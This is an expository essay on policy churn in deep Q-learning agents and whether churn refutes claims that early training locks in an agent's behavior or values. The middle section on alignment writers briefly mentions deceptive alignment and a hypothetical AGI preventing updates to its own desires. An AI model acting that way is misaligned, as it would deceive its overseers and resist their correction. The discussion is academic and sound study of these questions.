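# Policy churn and value instability as evidence against the lock-in of early behavior

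## The lock-in claim and the argument from churn

Policy churn is the rapid change, from one training update to the next, in the actions that a reinforcement-learning agent ranks highest. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues coined the term in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), after measuring how a widely used agent, the deep Q-network (DQN), changes while it learns to play Atari video games. They found that a single update changes the agent's preferred action in roughly a tenth of all game situations. This finding is in tension with an idea that several writers on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend) have taken seriously, that whatever a system learns early in training tends to become entrenched. If an agent's preferences change that fast, it is hard to see how what it learned first could last until the end of training. But early learning could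 last in several different senses, and churn is better evidence against some of them than against others.

### How a value-based agent learns

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for learning to make a sequence of decisions. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and enters a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Training aims to find a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards over the whole sequence (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). Many agents also discount future rewards by multiplying each one by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step before it arrives.

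A value-based agent learns Q-values and derives its policy from them. The Q-value of an action in a state is the agent's estimate of the total discounted reward that follows from taking that action there. To act, the agent can simply pick the action with the highest Q-value, called the greedy action.

A two-room world can show how this works. Let γ be 0.9, and let the agent begin each episode at the start with every estimate at zero. Suppose it happens to go left on its first few tries.

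| State | Action | What happens | Q-value after the first tries | Correct Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | left | reward 1, episode ends | 1 | 1 |
| Start | right | no reward, agent enters the corridor | 0 | 1.8 |
| Corridor | left | no reward, agent returns to the start | 0 | 1.62 |
| Corridor | right | reward 2, episode ends | 0 | 2 |

After those first tries, the greedy action at the start is "left". An agent that always takes the greedy action will go left forever and never learn that the corridor leads to twice the reward. The usual remedy is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε. If ε is 0.1 and there are two actions, the agent steps right from the start about once in twenty visits.

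Eventually the agent goes right in the corridor as well, collects the 2, and enters that number in its table. Real algorithms move an estimate only part of the way towards its new target, but here the agent overwrites the old number. The next time it steps right from the start, it receives no reward, but it looks up the best Q-value in the corridor, which is now 2, discounts it to 1.8, and enters that. The estimate for "right" is now higher than the estimate for "left". Updating one estimate towards a target that contains another estimate is called bootstrapping. It allows a distant reward to affect the estimates for earlier steps, and it spreads errors the same way.

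An Atari game has far too many possible screens for a table. DQN replaces the table with a neural network that takes in recent screen images and puts out one Q-value for each available action. Its training is a cycle. The agent plays for a few frames, mostly taking greedy actions, and stores each transition (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer, a large memory of past experience. Then it draws a random batch of old transitions from the buffer and computes a target for each one:

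target = reward + γ × (highest Q-value in the next state)

One step of gradient descent adjusts the network's weights slightly so that its estimates for the batch move closer to these targets, and play resumes. If the network computed its own targets, they would shift with every update, so DQN takes the Q-value in the formula from a target network, an older copy of the network that it refreshes only occasionally. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes this as slowing down a moving target.

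The DQN variant that Schaul and colleagues ran uses a network with 1.7 million weights to choose among 3 to 18 actions, depending on the game. It updates the network once every 16 frames of play, on a batch of 32 transitions, and refreshes its target network every 120,000 frames, or about every 7,500 updates.

An update to a network's weights can shift its estimates in states that the batch did not contain, whereas overwriting one entry in a table leaves the others unchanged. The buffer holds only experience that the agent collected under its own earlier policies.

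### What writers on alignment have claimed

The lock-in claim has no standard statement, and its most careful version is about machine learning in general. Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, call training path-dependent to the extent that small differences in the training process produce large differences in the finished model, particularly in how it handles inputs unlike its training data. They write that when path dependence is high, early interventions can be "quite potent in shaping how a model turns out", and that checking a model halfway through training gives developers real information about the finished model.

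They suggest several ways this could happen. A feature that the network learns early may work well enough that there is little pressure to learn a different one. Or there may be two stable ways of organizing the same knowledge, so that a small change during training either fades away or moves the model into the other arrangement, where it stays. They also consider the possibility that a late development erases the earlier structure. In one of their sketches, early training seems to decide between two components, until a new component arises near the end and destroys both.

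Hebbar and Hubinger remain mostly agnostic about which picture is right. They use "path dependence" as a single name for eight distinct properties, hypothesizing that these occur together, though they admit this is unproven. One of the eight is whether early circuits survive to the end of training. Another, much weaker property is whether repeated runs with different random seeds end up in different places.

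In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) discusses whether AI systems might behave well in training for ulterior reasons. His evidence from reinforcement learning supports only the weaker property. He calls path dependence "especially prevalent in RL" because the same setup, run several times, sometimes learns the task and sometimes learns next to nothing. This shows that runs differ, but not that their early parts caused the difference, since a run can also go wrong late.

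Early lessons do not always last in the path-dependent training that Hubinger describes, either. One of his examples is an agent trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, so the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. He expects models to learn many such rough proxies for the intended goal early on. Training may then refine the proxies until they match the goal, at which point there is no more pressure to change them. Or it may replace them with a pointer to the model's later, better understanding of the goal, and the old proxies disappear. When asked to choose, he leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

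Shard theory, a research program about how reinforcement forms an agent's values, comes closer to a lock-in claim about reinforcement learning itself. Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory*, gives the example of a baby who gets a lollipop onto his tongue more or less by accident. The sugar triggers a reinforcement event, which gives the computations that were active just before it "more staying power", so they are more likely to fire when the baby sees something similar. If the first success was not a fluke, these computations lead the baby to more lollipops and so to more reinforcement. Because reinforcement strengthens computations that then influence which reinforcement comes next, Udell describes such agents as having "path-dependent control over the reinforcement events they later steer into". He also says that the program will probably not work out.

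Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, starts from nearly the opposite expectation. He considers a hypothetical brain-like system in which one algorithm learns about the world while another adjusts the system's desires to fit its reward. As long as the second algorithm runs, desires drift towards whatever the reward function rewards. Early desires become permanent only if something stops these updates. The designers might switch them off or limit them, or the system might prevent them itself because it foresees that its desires would change. In the latter case, Byrnes writes, the outcome depends on "what desires the AGI acquires earlier versus later", and perhaps even on the random seed. He considers this a minor peril compared with the difficulty of extending fuzzy human concepts to new situations.

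The newest statement, Brown and Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), includes experiments. Brown and Young trained agents to reach an object of a particular color and shape in small mazes. They used PPO (proximal policy optimization), which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly instead of deriving actions from Q-values. They trained twelve agents on one goal for 3 million steps, then trained copies of them on a second goal for another 3 million, producing 96 two-stage agents. They tested every agent in mazes containing two objects, using all 276 pairs from a set of 24, and recorded which object it reached first.

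The agents' choices in these unfamiliar mazes were fairly coherent. A single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of pairs held out from the fitting. Features of the first goal kept their value after the second stage, even when the second goal did not share them. When the two goals did share a feature, the agents valued that feature more and the second goal's new feature much less, as if the existing preference had left little for the new feature to explain. This is good evidence that earlier training can have a lasting effect on what an agent pursues. However, "early" here means a complete training stage, which is very different from the first few thousand updates of a single run.

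### Four senses of lock-in

These writers do not all have the same thing in mind, and the differences decide what churn could possibly refute.

Action retention is the most literal sense of lock-in. In a given state, the agent keeps choosing the action it learned early. In the two-room world, it would still go left from the starting state after thousands of updates, even though its buffer by then contained many trips to the larger reward.

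Impaired learning means that early training leaves the network less able to learn from later data. For example, a network might fit its first few hundred transitions so closely that it can no longer fit new ones well. Even if its buffer were then filled with trips through the corridor, it would still estimate their value badly. The primacy bias, an agent's tendency to overfit its first experiences in a way that harms later learning, is a form of impaired learning. An agent with this bias need not repeat any of its early actions, and may instead behave erratically and never perform well.

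In a data trap, the agent can still learn, but its early behavior determines which data it gathers, so it never tries the alternatives. The clearest example is the purely greedy agent that goes left forever. If an experimenter adds a trip through the corridor to the agent's buffer and replays it a few times, the agent switches. This test could distinguish a trap from impaired learning. A trap can also be deliberate. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he does not want to acquire the desire for them, and he points out that an AI system with enough foresight could avoid experiences for the same reason.

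Finally, goal retention means that the agent keeps aiming at the same thing even if its actions vary. In Brown and Young's mazes, for example, an agent that favors crosses takes different turns in every maze because the cross is somewhere else each time, so a state-by-state list of its actions would show little constancy. A goal can even persist for a long while without affecting behavior. Byrnes, for instance, notes that he wants to visit Paris and never has. This sense is hard to apply to a Q-table, which contains estimates for actions but no separate entry for a goal. An observer would have to infer the goal from the outcomes the agent steers towards across many situations.

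### The argument

Nobody appears to have published the argument from churn against lock-in, so the version below is a reconstruction. Its factual starting point comes from Schaul and colleagues, but they were interested in what causes churn and how it helps an agent explore.

1. The greedy actions and Q-values of value-based agents keep changing throughout training.
2. An agent whose greedy actions keep changing has not retained its early behavior.
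3. Such instability is incompatible with lasting effects of early training.
4. Churn keeps the agent's experience varied, so early behavior cannot trap it.
5. What holds for value-based agents holds for the systems that the lock-in claim is about.

The conclusion is that early-learned behavior does not become entrenched in those systems.

The argument is appealing. If reinforcement makes the computations behind an action persist, as Udell claims, we would expect the action to remain the preferred one in its state for more than a handful of updates. Instead, an update on 32 remembered transitions is enough to change the preferred action in states across much of the game. It also seems doubtful that developers could inspect a model halfway through training and rely on the result, at least if they inspect a list of preferred actions.

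Premise 1 is an empirical report, and taken alone it contradicts none of the four senses. It covers two phenomena, changes in the greedy action and instability in the Q-values, which may have different causes. Unstable Q-values can climb far above any reward the agent could collect, a failure that researchers associate with the "deadly triad" of function approximation, bootstrapping and learning from data that other policies generated.

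Premise 2 concerns action retention, where churn should do the most damage. Even here, changes in greedy actions do not necessarily mean that early behavior is lost. A greedy action can change and then change back, so that the early action is still the greedy one most of the time. "Behavior" may also refer either to the action in each state or to what the agent accomplishes over an episode. For example, two routes through a maze can differ at every junction and still end at the same object.

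The argument depends most on premise 3, the claim of incompatibility. This premise concerns impaired learning and goal retention, the two senses in which something other than a particular action persists. If it were true, it would almost settle the matter alone, since retained actions and data traps are also lasting effects, and premises 2 and 4 would add little. But it is also the premise with the least support. Early training might damage a network in a way that makes it unstable, in which case the instability would be a symptom of a lasting effect rather than evidence against one. A more cautious opponent of the lock-in claim would drop premise 3 and draw a narrower conclusion about retained actions and trapped data.

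Premise 4 concerns the data trap and matches a published hypothesis by Schaul and colleagues that churn acts as a form of implicit exploration. In the two-room world, an update made for unrelated reasons could raise the estimate for "right" above the estimate for "left" at the start, and the agent would walk into the corridor without any random action from outside. But the premise also requires experience to vary in the direction of whatever the agent has been missing. If the larger reward lay behind twenty rooms instead of one, a lucky flip at the start would achieve very little, because the greedy actions in all the other rooms would have to point the right way at the same time.

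Premise 5 bears on all four senses because it extends the findings from DQN to the systems that alignment writers discuss, and none of these writers is mainly concerned with DQN. Hebbar and Hubinger discuss neural-network training in general. Brown and Young ran their experiments on PPO agents, and they give as a reason for the work that developers now train frontier AI systems in several successive stages. Byrnes's hypothetical system is the closest to DQN, since it learns a value function by bootstrapping. But it also plans with a model of the world, so it could revise many of its estimates and still steer towards the same outcome.

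## How often the greedy action changes

Most of the evidence for premise 1 comes from the experiments in which Schaul and colleagues first measured churn. They found that the greedy action changed in about a tenth of all states per update, averaged over games, states and stages of training. How much this figure implies about early behavior depends on how they computed it.

### The measure

For a single state s, the measure compares the policy before an update, π, with the policy after it, π′. It adds up the absolute changes in the probability of each action a and halves the sum:

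W(π, π′ | s) = ½ Σₐ |π(a|s) − π′(a|s)|

Halving avoids counting the same shift twice, since any probability that one action gains, others lose. If an agent goes left with probability 0.7 before the update and 0.4 after it, 0.3 of the probability has moved and W is 0.3. A greedy policy puts all its probability on one action, so W is 1 if the greedy action changed and 0 if it did not.

The average of W over all states is then the fraction of states in which the greedy action changed. It depends on how the states are weighted. Suppose an update changes the greedy action at the start of the two-room world but not in the corridor. With equal weights, the average is 0.5. If the weights come from a replay buffer in which nine out of ten transitions begin at the start, it is 0.9. Schaul and colleagues drew their states from the replay buffer, so their figures mostly describe states that the agent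 visits often.

Summing these averages over consecutive updates gives the cumulative policy change. If an agent's greedy action in one state switches from left to right, back to left and then to right again, that state contributes 3 units, although one switch would have produced the same final action. Changing directly from the initial policy to the final one would give a total of at most 1.

DQN already stores nearly everything needed for the measurement. It periodically copies the online network, the one in training, into the target network, so one update after each copy, the target network is exactly one update behind. At that point, Schaul and colleagues gave both networks the same batch of states from replay memory and counted how often their greedy actions differed. Their DQN variant allows this comparison only once every 7,500 updates, but that is still more than a thousand times in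 a full run.

### The 2022 figures

Schaul and colleagues tested two agents, DoubleDQN and R2D2, on 15 Atari games, with three runs per game. In DoubleDQN, the online network picks the next action for the training target and the target network supplies that action's value, which reduces the overestimation seen in the original DQN. R2D2's network has a memory that carries over from one step to the next. R2D2 also collects experience from 192 copies of the game at once, and each of its updates uses 2,560 transitions, compared with 32 for DoubleDQN.

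A single update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and about 6% for R2D2. For comparison, an agent that picked its greedy actions at random after every update would change them in 67% of states if it had 3 actions and in 94% if it had 18. DoubleDQN makes about 10 million updates in a full run, so it changes the greedy action in each state about a million times on average.

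Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners of deep reinforcement learning, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes for the greedy action to change in 10% of states. The answers ranged from 1 to 1,000,000, with a median of 1,000, but the measured number is about 1.

Churn also continues when there is nothing left to improve. In Pong, DoubleDQN reaches a level of play that is arguably optimal, and after that each update still changes the greedy action in about 5% of states. This is probably the best evidence in the paper that much of the change has nothing to do with getting better at the game. (In runs without random exploratory actions, Pong churn did eventually seem to decay.)

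Schaul and colleagues compared churn in the first and last quarters of training and found a clear drop only in R2D2. DoubleDQN often churned most at the beginning, but not in every game. A poorly trained agent can also have low churn. In Freeway, one DoubleDQN run learned to play well, while two others collapsed to a score of zero and had much lower churn.

The effect does not seem specific to Atari. R2D2 had a higher rate, about 20% per update, on six levels of DM-Lab, a set of three-dimensional environments. Among the Atari games, the amount of churn did not clearly vary with the number of useful actions, the frequency or size of rewards, or how strongly the score depends on staying alive.

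### How this compares with other kinds of learning

An agent that starts with a random policy has to change it to improve, but an efficient method changes the action in a typical state once or twice at most, compared with a million times for DoubleDQN. Schaul and colleagues tested two such methods on a grid of four connected rooms. Value iteration, which sweeps through a table of all states and recomputes every value exactly, took 37 sweeps to reach the correct values and accumulated a policy change of 0.57. Policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy completely and switching to the greedy actions, took three rounds and accumulated 1.82.

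These methods have exact knowledge of the environment and use no neural network, so the comparison is not quite fair. An ordinary image classifier is a closer comparison. Schaul and colleagues trained a small network to recognize the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, treating its predicted probabilities for the ten labels as the "policy". By the time its training error had fallen to 2%, after between 1,000 and 10,000 updates, the average image had gone through the equivalent of about ten label switches, a change of between 0.1% and 1% per update. A neural network trained on small random batches evidently does not have to churn at DQN's rate.

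However, the greedy action can also change often when Q-values are stored in a table. Suppose a state has two actions whose correct Q-values are both 1, the estimates start at 0 and 0.05, and each update moves one estimate a tenth of the way to its target. Updating the lower estimate raises it to 0.1 and makes its action greedy. Updating the other raises it to 0.145, and the greedy action switches back. If the updates keep alternating, each one changes the greedy action until the estimates have practically converged. Schaul and colleagues describe a similar case to show that cumulative policy change can be made arbitrarily large without a neural network. They doubt that this effect accounts for much of the churn in Atari agents.

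### Which explanations the experiments rule out

Churn is not just switching between actions that always have the same effect. An Atari joystick has 18 settings, but in Pong only up, down and doing nothing make a difference, so an agent could switch constantly between settings with identical effects. Schaul and colleagues tested whether this explained churn by recording which action replaced which. In Pong, the switches did not follow the groups of settings that have the same effect. The researchers then gave R2D2 three copies of every action, 54 in total, without marking them as copies. If redundancy drove churn, most switches should have been between copies of the same action, but they were not. These tests leave open whether two different actions happen to lead to equally good results in a particular state.

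Another possible cause of churn is the agent's changing data. A new policy visits new states, and training on those states changes the network, which changes the policy again. To break this loop, Schaul and colleagues trained DoubleDQN normally for 50 million frames and then split the network into two copies. A frozen copy played the game and generated all further data, while the other copy kept learning from that data without influencing it. The learning copy still churned at a high rate, so the loop between behavior and data cannot be the main cause.

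In the forked setting the data are stable, but the training targets still change with every refresh of the target network. Schaul and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which they replaced the targets with Monte Carlo returns, the discounted sums of the rewards the frozen player subsequently collected. These returns don't depend on the learner's own estimates, so training became ordinary regression on fixed, though noisy, numbers, yet churn stayed at a similar level.

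This result matters for the argument against lock-in because premise 1 combines churn with unstable Q-values. The standard account of Q-values that grow without limit requires bootstrapping. Churn continued after the experimenters removed bootstrapping, so an agent can have churn without runaway Q-values, and evidence about runaway values is not necessarily evidence about churn. However, the learner inherited a network that had already trained for 50 million frames with bootstrapping. The experiment therefore shows that churn can continue without bootstrapping, but not that a network trained on fixed targets from the beginning would churn as much.

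In the forked experiments, only changing the network itself had a large effect. Schaul and colleagues froze the lower layers after 50 million frames and trained only the last one to four. Churn rose with the number of trainable layers, with by far the biggest increase between one layer and more than one. Churn was much lower with a single trainable layer, where the Q-values are a linear function of fixed features. That layer still uses the same weights in all states, so an update can affect states outside the batch. Shared weights alone are therefore not enough to produce churn on the scale of DQN, and training also has to be able to change the features.

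To check this from the opposite direction, Schaul and colleagues built up to a DQN-like agent step by step in a toy game called Catch, in which the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball. Catch has so few states that value iteration solves it exactly, in 10 sweeps and with a cumulative change of only 0.09. (The figure is so low partly because several actions are equally good in most states.) The next agents in the series were:

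- Q-learning with a table, updated one transition at a time;
- Q-learning with a network that has one hidden layer;
- Q-learning with three hidden layers;
- the same deep network with a replay buffer, batches of 32 and a more advanced optimizer, which approximates DQN.

The series also had side branches, including a network trained directly on the correct Q-values. All the agents learned to play perfectly. Of the factors that varied along the series, using a neural network was by far the most closely associated with churn. Other factors had weaker or mixed effects. Lowering the learning rate during training reduced the churn that remained after convergence. Widening the hidden layers increased churn in the DQN-like agent but decreased it in the simpler three-layer agent.

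Schaul and colleagues conclude that churn requires both a nonlinear network, in which any update can affect every state, and a noisy learning process. The noise could come from small batches, large learning rates, unreliable targets or an uneven mix of actions in the data. This hypothesis fits the experiments, but they did not isolate each source of noise. It is also consistent with the stable MNIST classifier, whose labels are almost free of noise. But the classifier also learns directly which label to choose, whereas DQN learns values and derives its choice from small differences between them.

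### What the average hides

The count of a million changes per state includes every change back to an earlier action, so some early preferences could still survive. Comparing policies many updates apart gives a better indication of lasting change.

Schaul and colleagues also compared R2D2's current policy with earlier ones. In most games, the share of states where the greedy action differed grew quickly over the first few updates, then levelled off at between 20% and 60%. It was usually not much larger after 100 updates than after 20. If each update had changed the greedy action in a fresh random 6% of states, more than 99% of states would have changed at least once within 100 updates, and with 18 actions to choose from, few would have returned to their original action by chance. The same states seem to keep changing while others don't, and Schaul and colleagues also read the result as a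 sign that churn affects only a subset of states. The pattern in DoubleDQN varied by game. In Gravitar the difference kept growing with more updates, while in Skiing it was almost as large after one update as after 100.

So the average rate of churn is compatible with the greedy action hardly ever changing in a large set of states. This weakens the case against action retention but does not establish retention. A hundred updates are only a four-hundredth of R2D2's training in these experiments, and a preference can last that long and still disappear by the end. Settling the question would require comparing the greedy action in each state early in a run with the greedy action in the same state at the end.

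Measured churn also depends on which states are sampled. In Catch, every episode began with the paddle in the center, and the greedy action changed disproportionately often in the starting states. When Schaul and colleagues let the paddle start anywhere, the difference disappeared. Other things being equal, the greedy action changed more often in states that the agent updated more often. An average over the replay buffer may therefore overstate churn in rarely visited states, which matter most to anyone worried about how an agent behaves in unfamiliar situations.

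The size of an update also matters, as Schaul and colleagues acknowledge. If an agent learned from the same data in fewer, larger batches, there would be fewer intermediate policies to compare, and so fewer changes to count. R2D2 made only 40,000 updates in these experiments. At 6% per update, that is about 2,400 changes per state, several hundred times fewer than in DoubleDQN, although both agents trained on roughly 200 million frames. DoubleDQN's figure of a million changes per state is therefore due as much to its many small updates as to its rate of churn.

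Finally, W includes intended changes as well as unintended ones. When the agent in the two-room world learns to go right, for example, that improvement counts as a policy change of 1 in the starting state. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) counts only changes in the network's output for inputs that were not in the training batch. This narrower definition should make little difference to the 2022 figures, because DoubleDQN trains on 32 transitions at a time from a buffer of a million, so nearly every state in a random test batch lies outside the training batch.

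A change outside the batch can still be useful. DQN uses a network instead of a table so that it can apply what it learned from one screen to similar screens. Tang and Berseth tested what happens when these changes are suppressed. They trained DoubleDQN on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari-style games, and compared each network with its own versions from up to 20 updates earlier. The share of states with a different greedy action climbed to over 20%. They then added a penalty for changing the Q-values of a second random batch during each update. In Breakout, where they compared training with and without the penalty directly, greedy actions changed much less often with it. Across the games, agents trained with the penalty learned faster and reached higher scores, so they evidently did not need all of those changes to learn.

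### Churn in newer agents

*Beyond The Rainbow* (Clark, Towers and colleagues, 2024) appears to contain the most recent direct measurement of policy churn in a value-based agent. Its agent, BTR, adds six later improvements to Rainbow, which combined six improvements to DQN. BTR matches or beats human experts on 52 of 60 Atari games. Clark and colleagues measured its churn on one game, Phoenix, in which the player has to dodge projectiles by narrow margins. After 200 million frames of training, one further update changed the greedy action in 3.8% of states (95% confidence interval 3.3% to 4.2%). Because BTR was fully trained by then, this figure is best compared with the 5% for DoubleDQN in Pong after that agent had stopped improving.

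Clark and colleagues also trained versions of BTR that each lacked one component. Churn rose to 11.0% without Munchausen learning, which adds a term to the training target that penalizes actions that are unlikely under the current policy and so tends to reinforce existing preferences. Churn fell to 0.5% without implicit quantile networks (IQN), which estimate the whole range of possible returns instead of only their average. Removing any one of three other components left churn between 3.3% and 4.5%.

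IQN may have this effect because it computes its estimates from randomly drawn points of the return distribution. Two evaluations of the same weights can then disagree about the best action when actions have similar estimated values, so part of the 3.8% may be sampling noise.

The table below compares these rates with the 2022 figures. The last column shows each rate multiplied by the number of updates in a run. For BTR, this assumes the rate at the end of training held throughout, so those entries are rough.

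| Agent | Tested on | Transitions per update | Updates per run | Churn per update | Implied changes per state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoubleDQN | 15 Atari games | 32 | about 10 million | 9% | about 1 million |
| R2D2 | 15 Atari games | 2,560 | 40,000 | 6% | about 2,400 |
| BTR | Phoenix | 256 | 781,000 | 3.8% | about 30,000 |
| BTR without Munchausen | Phoenix | 256 | 781,000 | 11.0% | about 86,000 |
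| BTR without IQN | Phoenix | 256 | 781,000 | 0.5% | about 4,000 |

The two reduced versions of BTR scored almost the same in Phoenix, about 184,000 points without Munchausen and 187,000 without IQN, although their churn rates differed by a factor of more than 20. The complete agent scored about 330,000. At least in this game, an agent's churn rate poorly predicts how well it plays.

The evidence is indirect for PQN, a recent and simpler relative of DQN that trains without a replay buffer or a target network. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) tested PQN agents whose Q-values were rounded to a fixed grid, which removed tiny differences between actions. With rounding, separately trained agents agreed more often on which action to take, which suggests that many of PQN's greedy choices depend on differences small enough for an update to reverse. But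 agreement between agents doesn't measure churn, since two agents can agree at the end of training however often their greedy actions changed during it.

In *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) studied agents that have to keep adapting to new tasks. They found that churn increased over a run as the agents lost plasticity, the ability to learn new things. This is evidence against treating churn as a sign that an agent remains open to change.

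The 2022 figure is therefore still the right order of magnitude for agents that resemble DQN, where a single update changes the greedy action in several percent of states. But the rate varies across value-based agents. BTR churns at less than half of DoubleDQN's average rate, and removing one component lowers the rate to one state in 200. Premise 1 is well supported for DQN and its close relatives, but an agent can learn Q-values with a deep network and play Phoenix far better than a human expert while churning very little.

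## Why one update changes the preferred action in many states

An update can change the greedy action in states outside the batch because the network computes every Q-value from the same weights, so correcting one estimate also changes others. Most of these changes are tiny, but they matter because the Q-values of two competing actions often differ by even less.

### How an update reaches other states

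Suppose the agent trains on a single pair, action a in state s. Let θ be the list of all the network's weights and Q(s, a) its current estimate. The error δ is the target minus this estimate, and the step size α controls how far the weights move. The gradient g(s, a) is a list with one number per weight, giving the rate at which Q(s, a) rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent changes the weights to

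θ′ = θ + α δ g(s, a)

Now take a different pair, action b in state z, which was not in the batch. If the step is small, Q(z, b) changes by roughly the change in each weight times its own sensitivity to that weight, added up over all weights:

change in Q(z, b) ≈ g(z, b) · (θ′ − θ) = α × δ × k, where k = g(z, b) · g(s, a)

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The number k is one entry of the neural tangent kernel, which has an entry for each combination of two state-action pairs. The approximation leaves out terms that shrink with the square of the step. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019) used it in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* to study why Q-values sometimes grow out of control. When the agent trains on a batch, the change is α times the average of δ × k over the pairs in the batch.

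In a Q-table, each estimate is its own weight, so the gradients of two different state-action pairs never overlap and k is 0. In a network, k is large when the same weights raise both estimates, and it is rarely exactly 0. This overlap also lets the network use what it learns from one screen on similar screens, and the formula applies equally to helpful and unhelpful changes.

The calculation assumes plain gradient descent. The DoubleDQN agent that Schaul and colleagues tested used the RMSProp optimizer, which rescales the step for each weight. Some weights therefore influence the sum more than others, but an update for one state still affects other states.

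Achiam and colleagues measured the kernel in untrained networks of the kind that control simulated robots, using 1,000 state-action pairs from each of three environments. For each pair, they divided the average size of the entries linking it to other pairs by the entry linking it to itself. This ratio tended to rise with the number of layers and was commonly largest for networks with ReLU units, which DQN uses. Layer width made no clear difference. Networks with sine units had less overlap between pairs, and in one control agent their Q-values moved more accurately towards the training targets. Despite the reduced overlap, that agent generally scored worse, although the researchers had not retuned it for the new units.

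The formula also suggests a reason why churn fell so sharply when Schaul and colleagues trained only the last layer. The kernel is a sum over trainable weights, so freezing the lower layers removes their contribution. Churn may have fallen because of this smaller sum rather than because the network's features had stopped changing. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

In recent theory, updates can spread even when the kernel does not change. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2026) analyzes Q-learning in the limit of infinitely wide networks, where the kernel stays constant throughout training. The batches change during training, and the targets stay fixed between refreshes. The choice and order of the batches still significantly affect the final Q-values. The paper tests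 the theory on a small deterministic grid and does not measure churn, so how much churn a constant kernel would produce is an open question.

### Why small changes are enough

Suppose an agent values two actions in one state at 10.00 and 9.98. It then trains on a transition from another state, with an error of 1 and a step size of 0.01. The kernel entries linking the trained state-action pair to the two actions are 2 and 5, respectively.

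| | Before | Change (α × δ × k) | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 10.00 | 0.01 × 1 × 2 = 0.02 | 10.02 |
| Second action | 9.98 | 0.01 × 1 × 5 = 0.05 | 10.03 |

The greedy action has changed, although neither value moved by more than about half a percent. If the two kernel entries had been equal, both values would have risen by the same amount and the greedy action would have stayed the same. The second action overtakes the first only if the difference between their changes in value (here 0.03) exceeds the action gap, which is the difference between their values before the update (here 0.02).

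Churn can change an agent's preferred action without erasing most of what the agent learned early. In this example, the agent estimates that both actions are worth about 10 before and after the update, and loses only its ranking of the two. An early preference with a large action gap would have survived the same update, so we should expect churn to reverse weak preferences much more often than strong ones.

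Small gaps between the Q-values of different actions are common when an agent acts often and can undo its mistakes. In the corridor of the two-room world, going left instead of right delays the larger reward by two steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the correct Q-values are 1.62 for left and 2 for right, a gap of 0.38. With DQN's discount factor of 0.99, the gap shrinks to about 0.04, or 2% of the value. An Atari agent chooses an action about fifteen times per second, and a single wrong choice often reduces its return very little.

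Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015) point out in *Increasing the Action Gap* that a small gap between action values can understate how much an agent loses by ranking the actions wrongly. In their example, an agent can eat cake for an immediate reward, at the risk of ending up in a permanently bad state, or abstain. The Q-value of eating is lower by a tiny amount ε, so an error of that size is enough to make the agent eat. But that Q-value assumes the agent eats once and abstains from then on. An agent whose greedy action is "eat" will eat every time, and so loses nearly 2ε when the discount factor is close to 1.

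Advantage Learning, a method that Leemon Baird introduced in the 1990s, widens the gaps deliberately. It lowers the training target of each action by a fraction β of the amount by which that action trails the best one:

new target = usual target − β × (highest Q-value in the state − Q-value of this action)

The best action's target stays the same because its gap is zero. If the values converge, each of the other gaps becomes 1/(1 − β) times as large. With β at 0.9, the gap of 0.02 in the example would grow to 0.2, and the update would no longer change the greedy action. Bellemare and colleagues proved that Advantage Learning still leads to an optimal policy when the calculations are exact.

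Schaul and colleagues compared Advantage Learning with ordinary double Q-learning on five Atari games. Advantage Learning consistently increased action gaps and substantially reduced churn. Among runs of the same algorithm, larger gaps also went with less churn. We would expect this from the formula, but Advantage Learning changes the training targets throughout, so the comparison does not show that larger gaps alone reduced churn.

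The BTR agent provides another test. Its Munchausen component adds a term to the target that becomes the Advantage Learning correction as the policy behind it approaches a greedy one. When Clark and colleagues removed this component, churn in Phoenix nearly tripled and the average action gap fell from 0.282 to 0.055. Removing implicit quantile networks also shrank the gap, to 0.180, but lowered churn. Gap size alone therefore cannot predict churn. Churn depends on how large the gaps are compared with how far the values move, and the random draws in quantile networks may add movement. The average gap also does not show how many states are close to a tie. These results come from one game with three runs per version.

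Part of the effect comes from acting greedily. A softmax policy instead gives each action a probability that rises smoothly with its Q-value, and a temperature controls how strongly the policy favors the highest-valued action. With a temperature of 1, the update in the example would lower the first action's probability from 50.5% to 49.8%. With a temperature of 0.01, the same update would lower it from 88% to 27%.

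Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) proved a general bound of this kind in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. If the temperature is at least the largest difference between two sets of Q-values, divided by a constant κ, the two softmax policies differ by at most 2κ in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Hussing and colleagues use the result to make separately trained agents behave alike, but the proof works for any two sets of Q-values in the same state, so it also covers the values before and after an update.

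### Why the changes do not die out

The formula explains how a single update can change the greedy action in other states, but not why this continues after the agent has stopped improving. If every error went to zero, the changes would stop. Schaul and colleagues hypothesize that the churn comes from a nonlinear network combined with noisy learning. The network makes most kernel entries nonzero, and the noise prevents the errors from settling at zero, so the changes continue.

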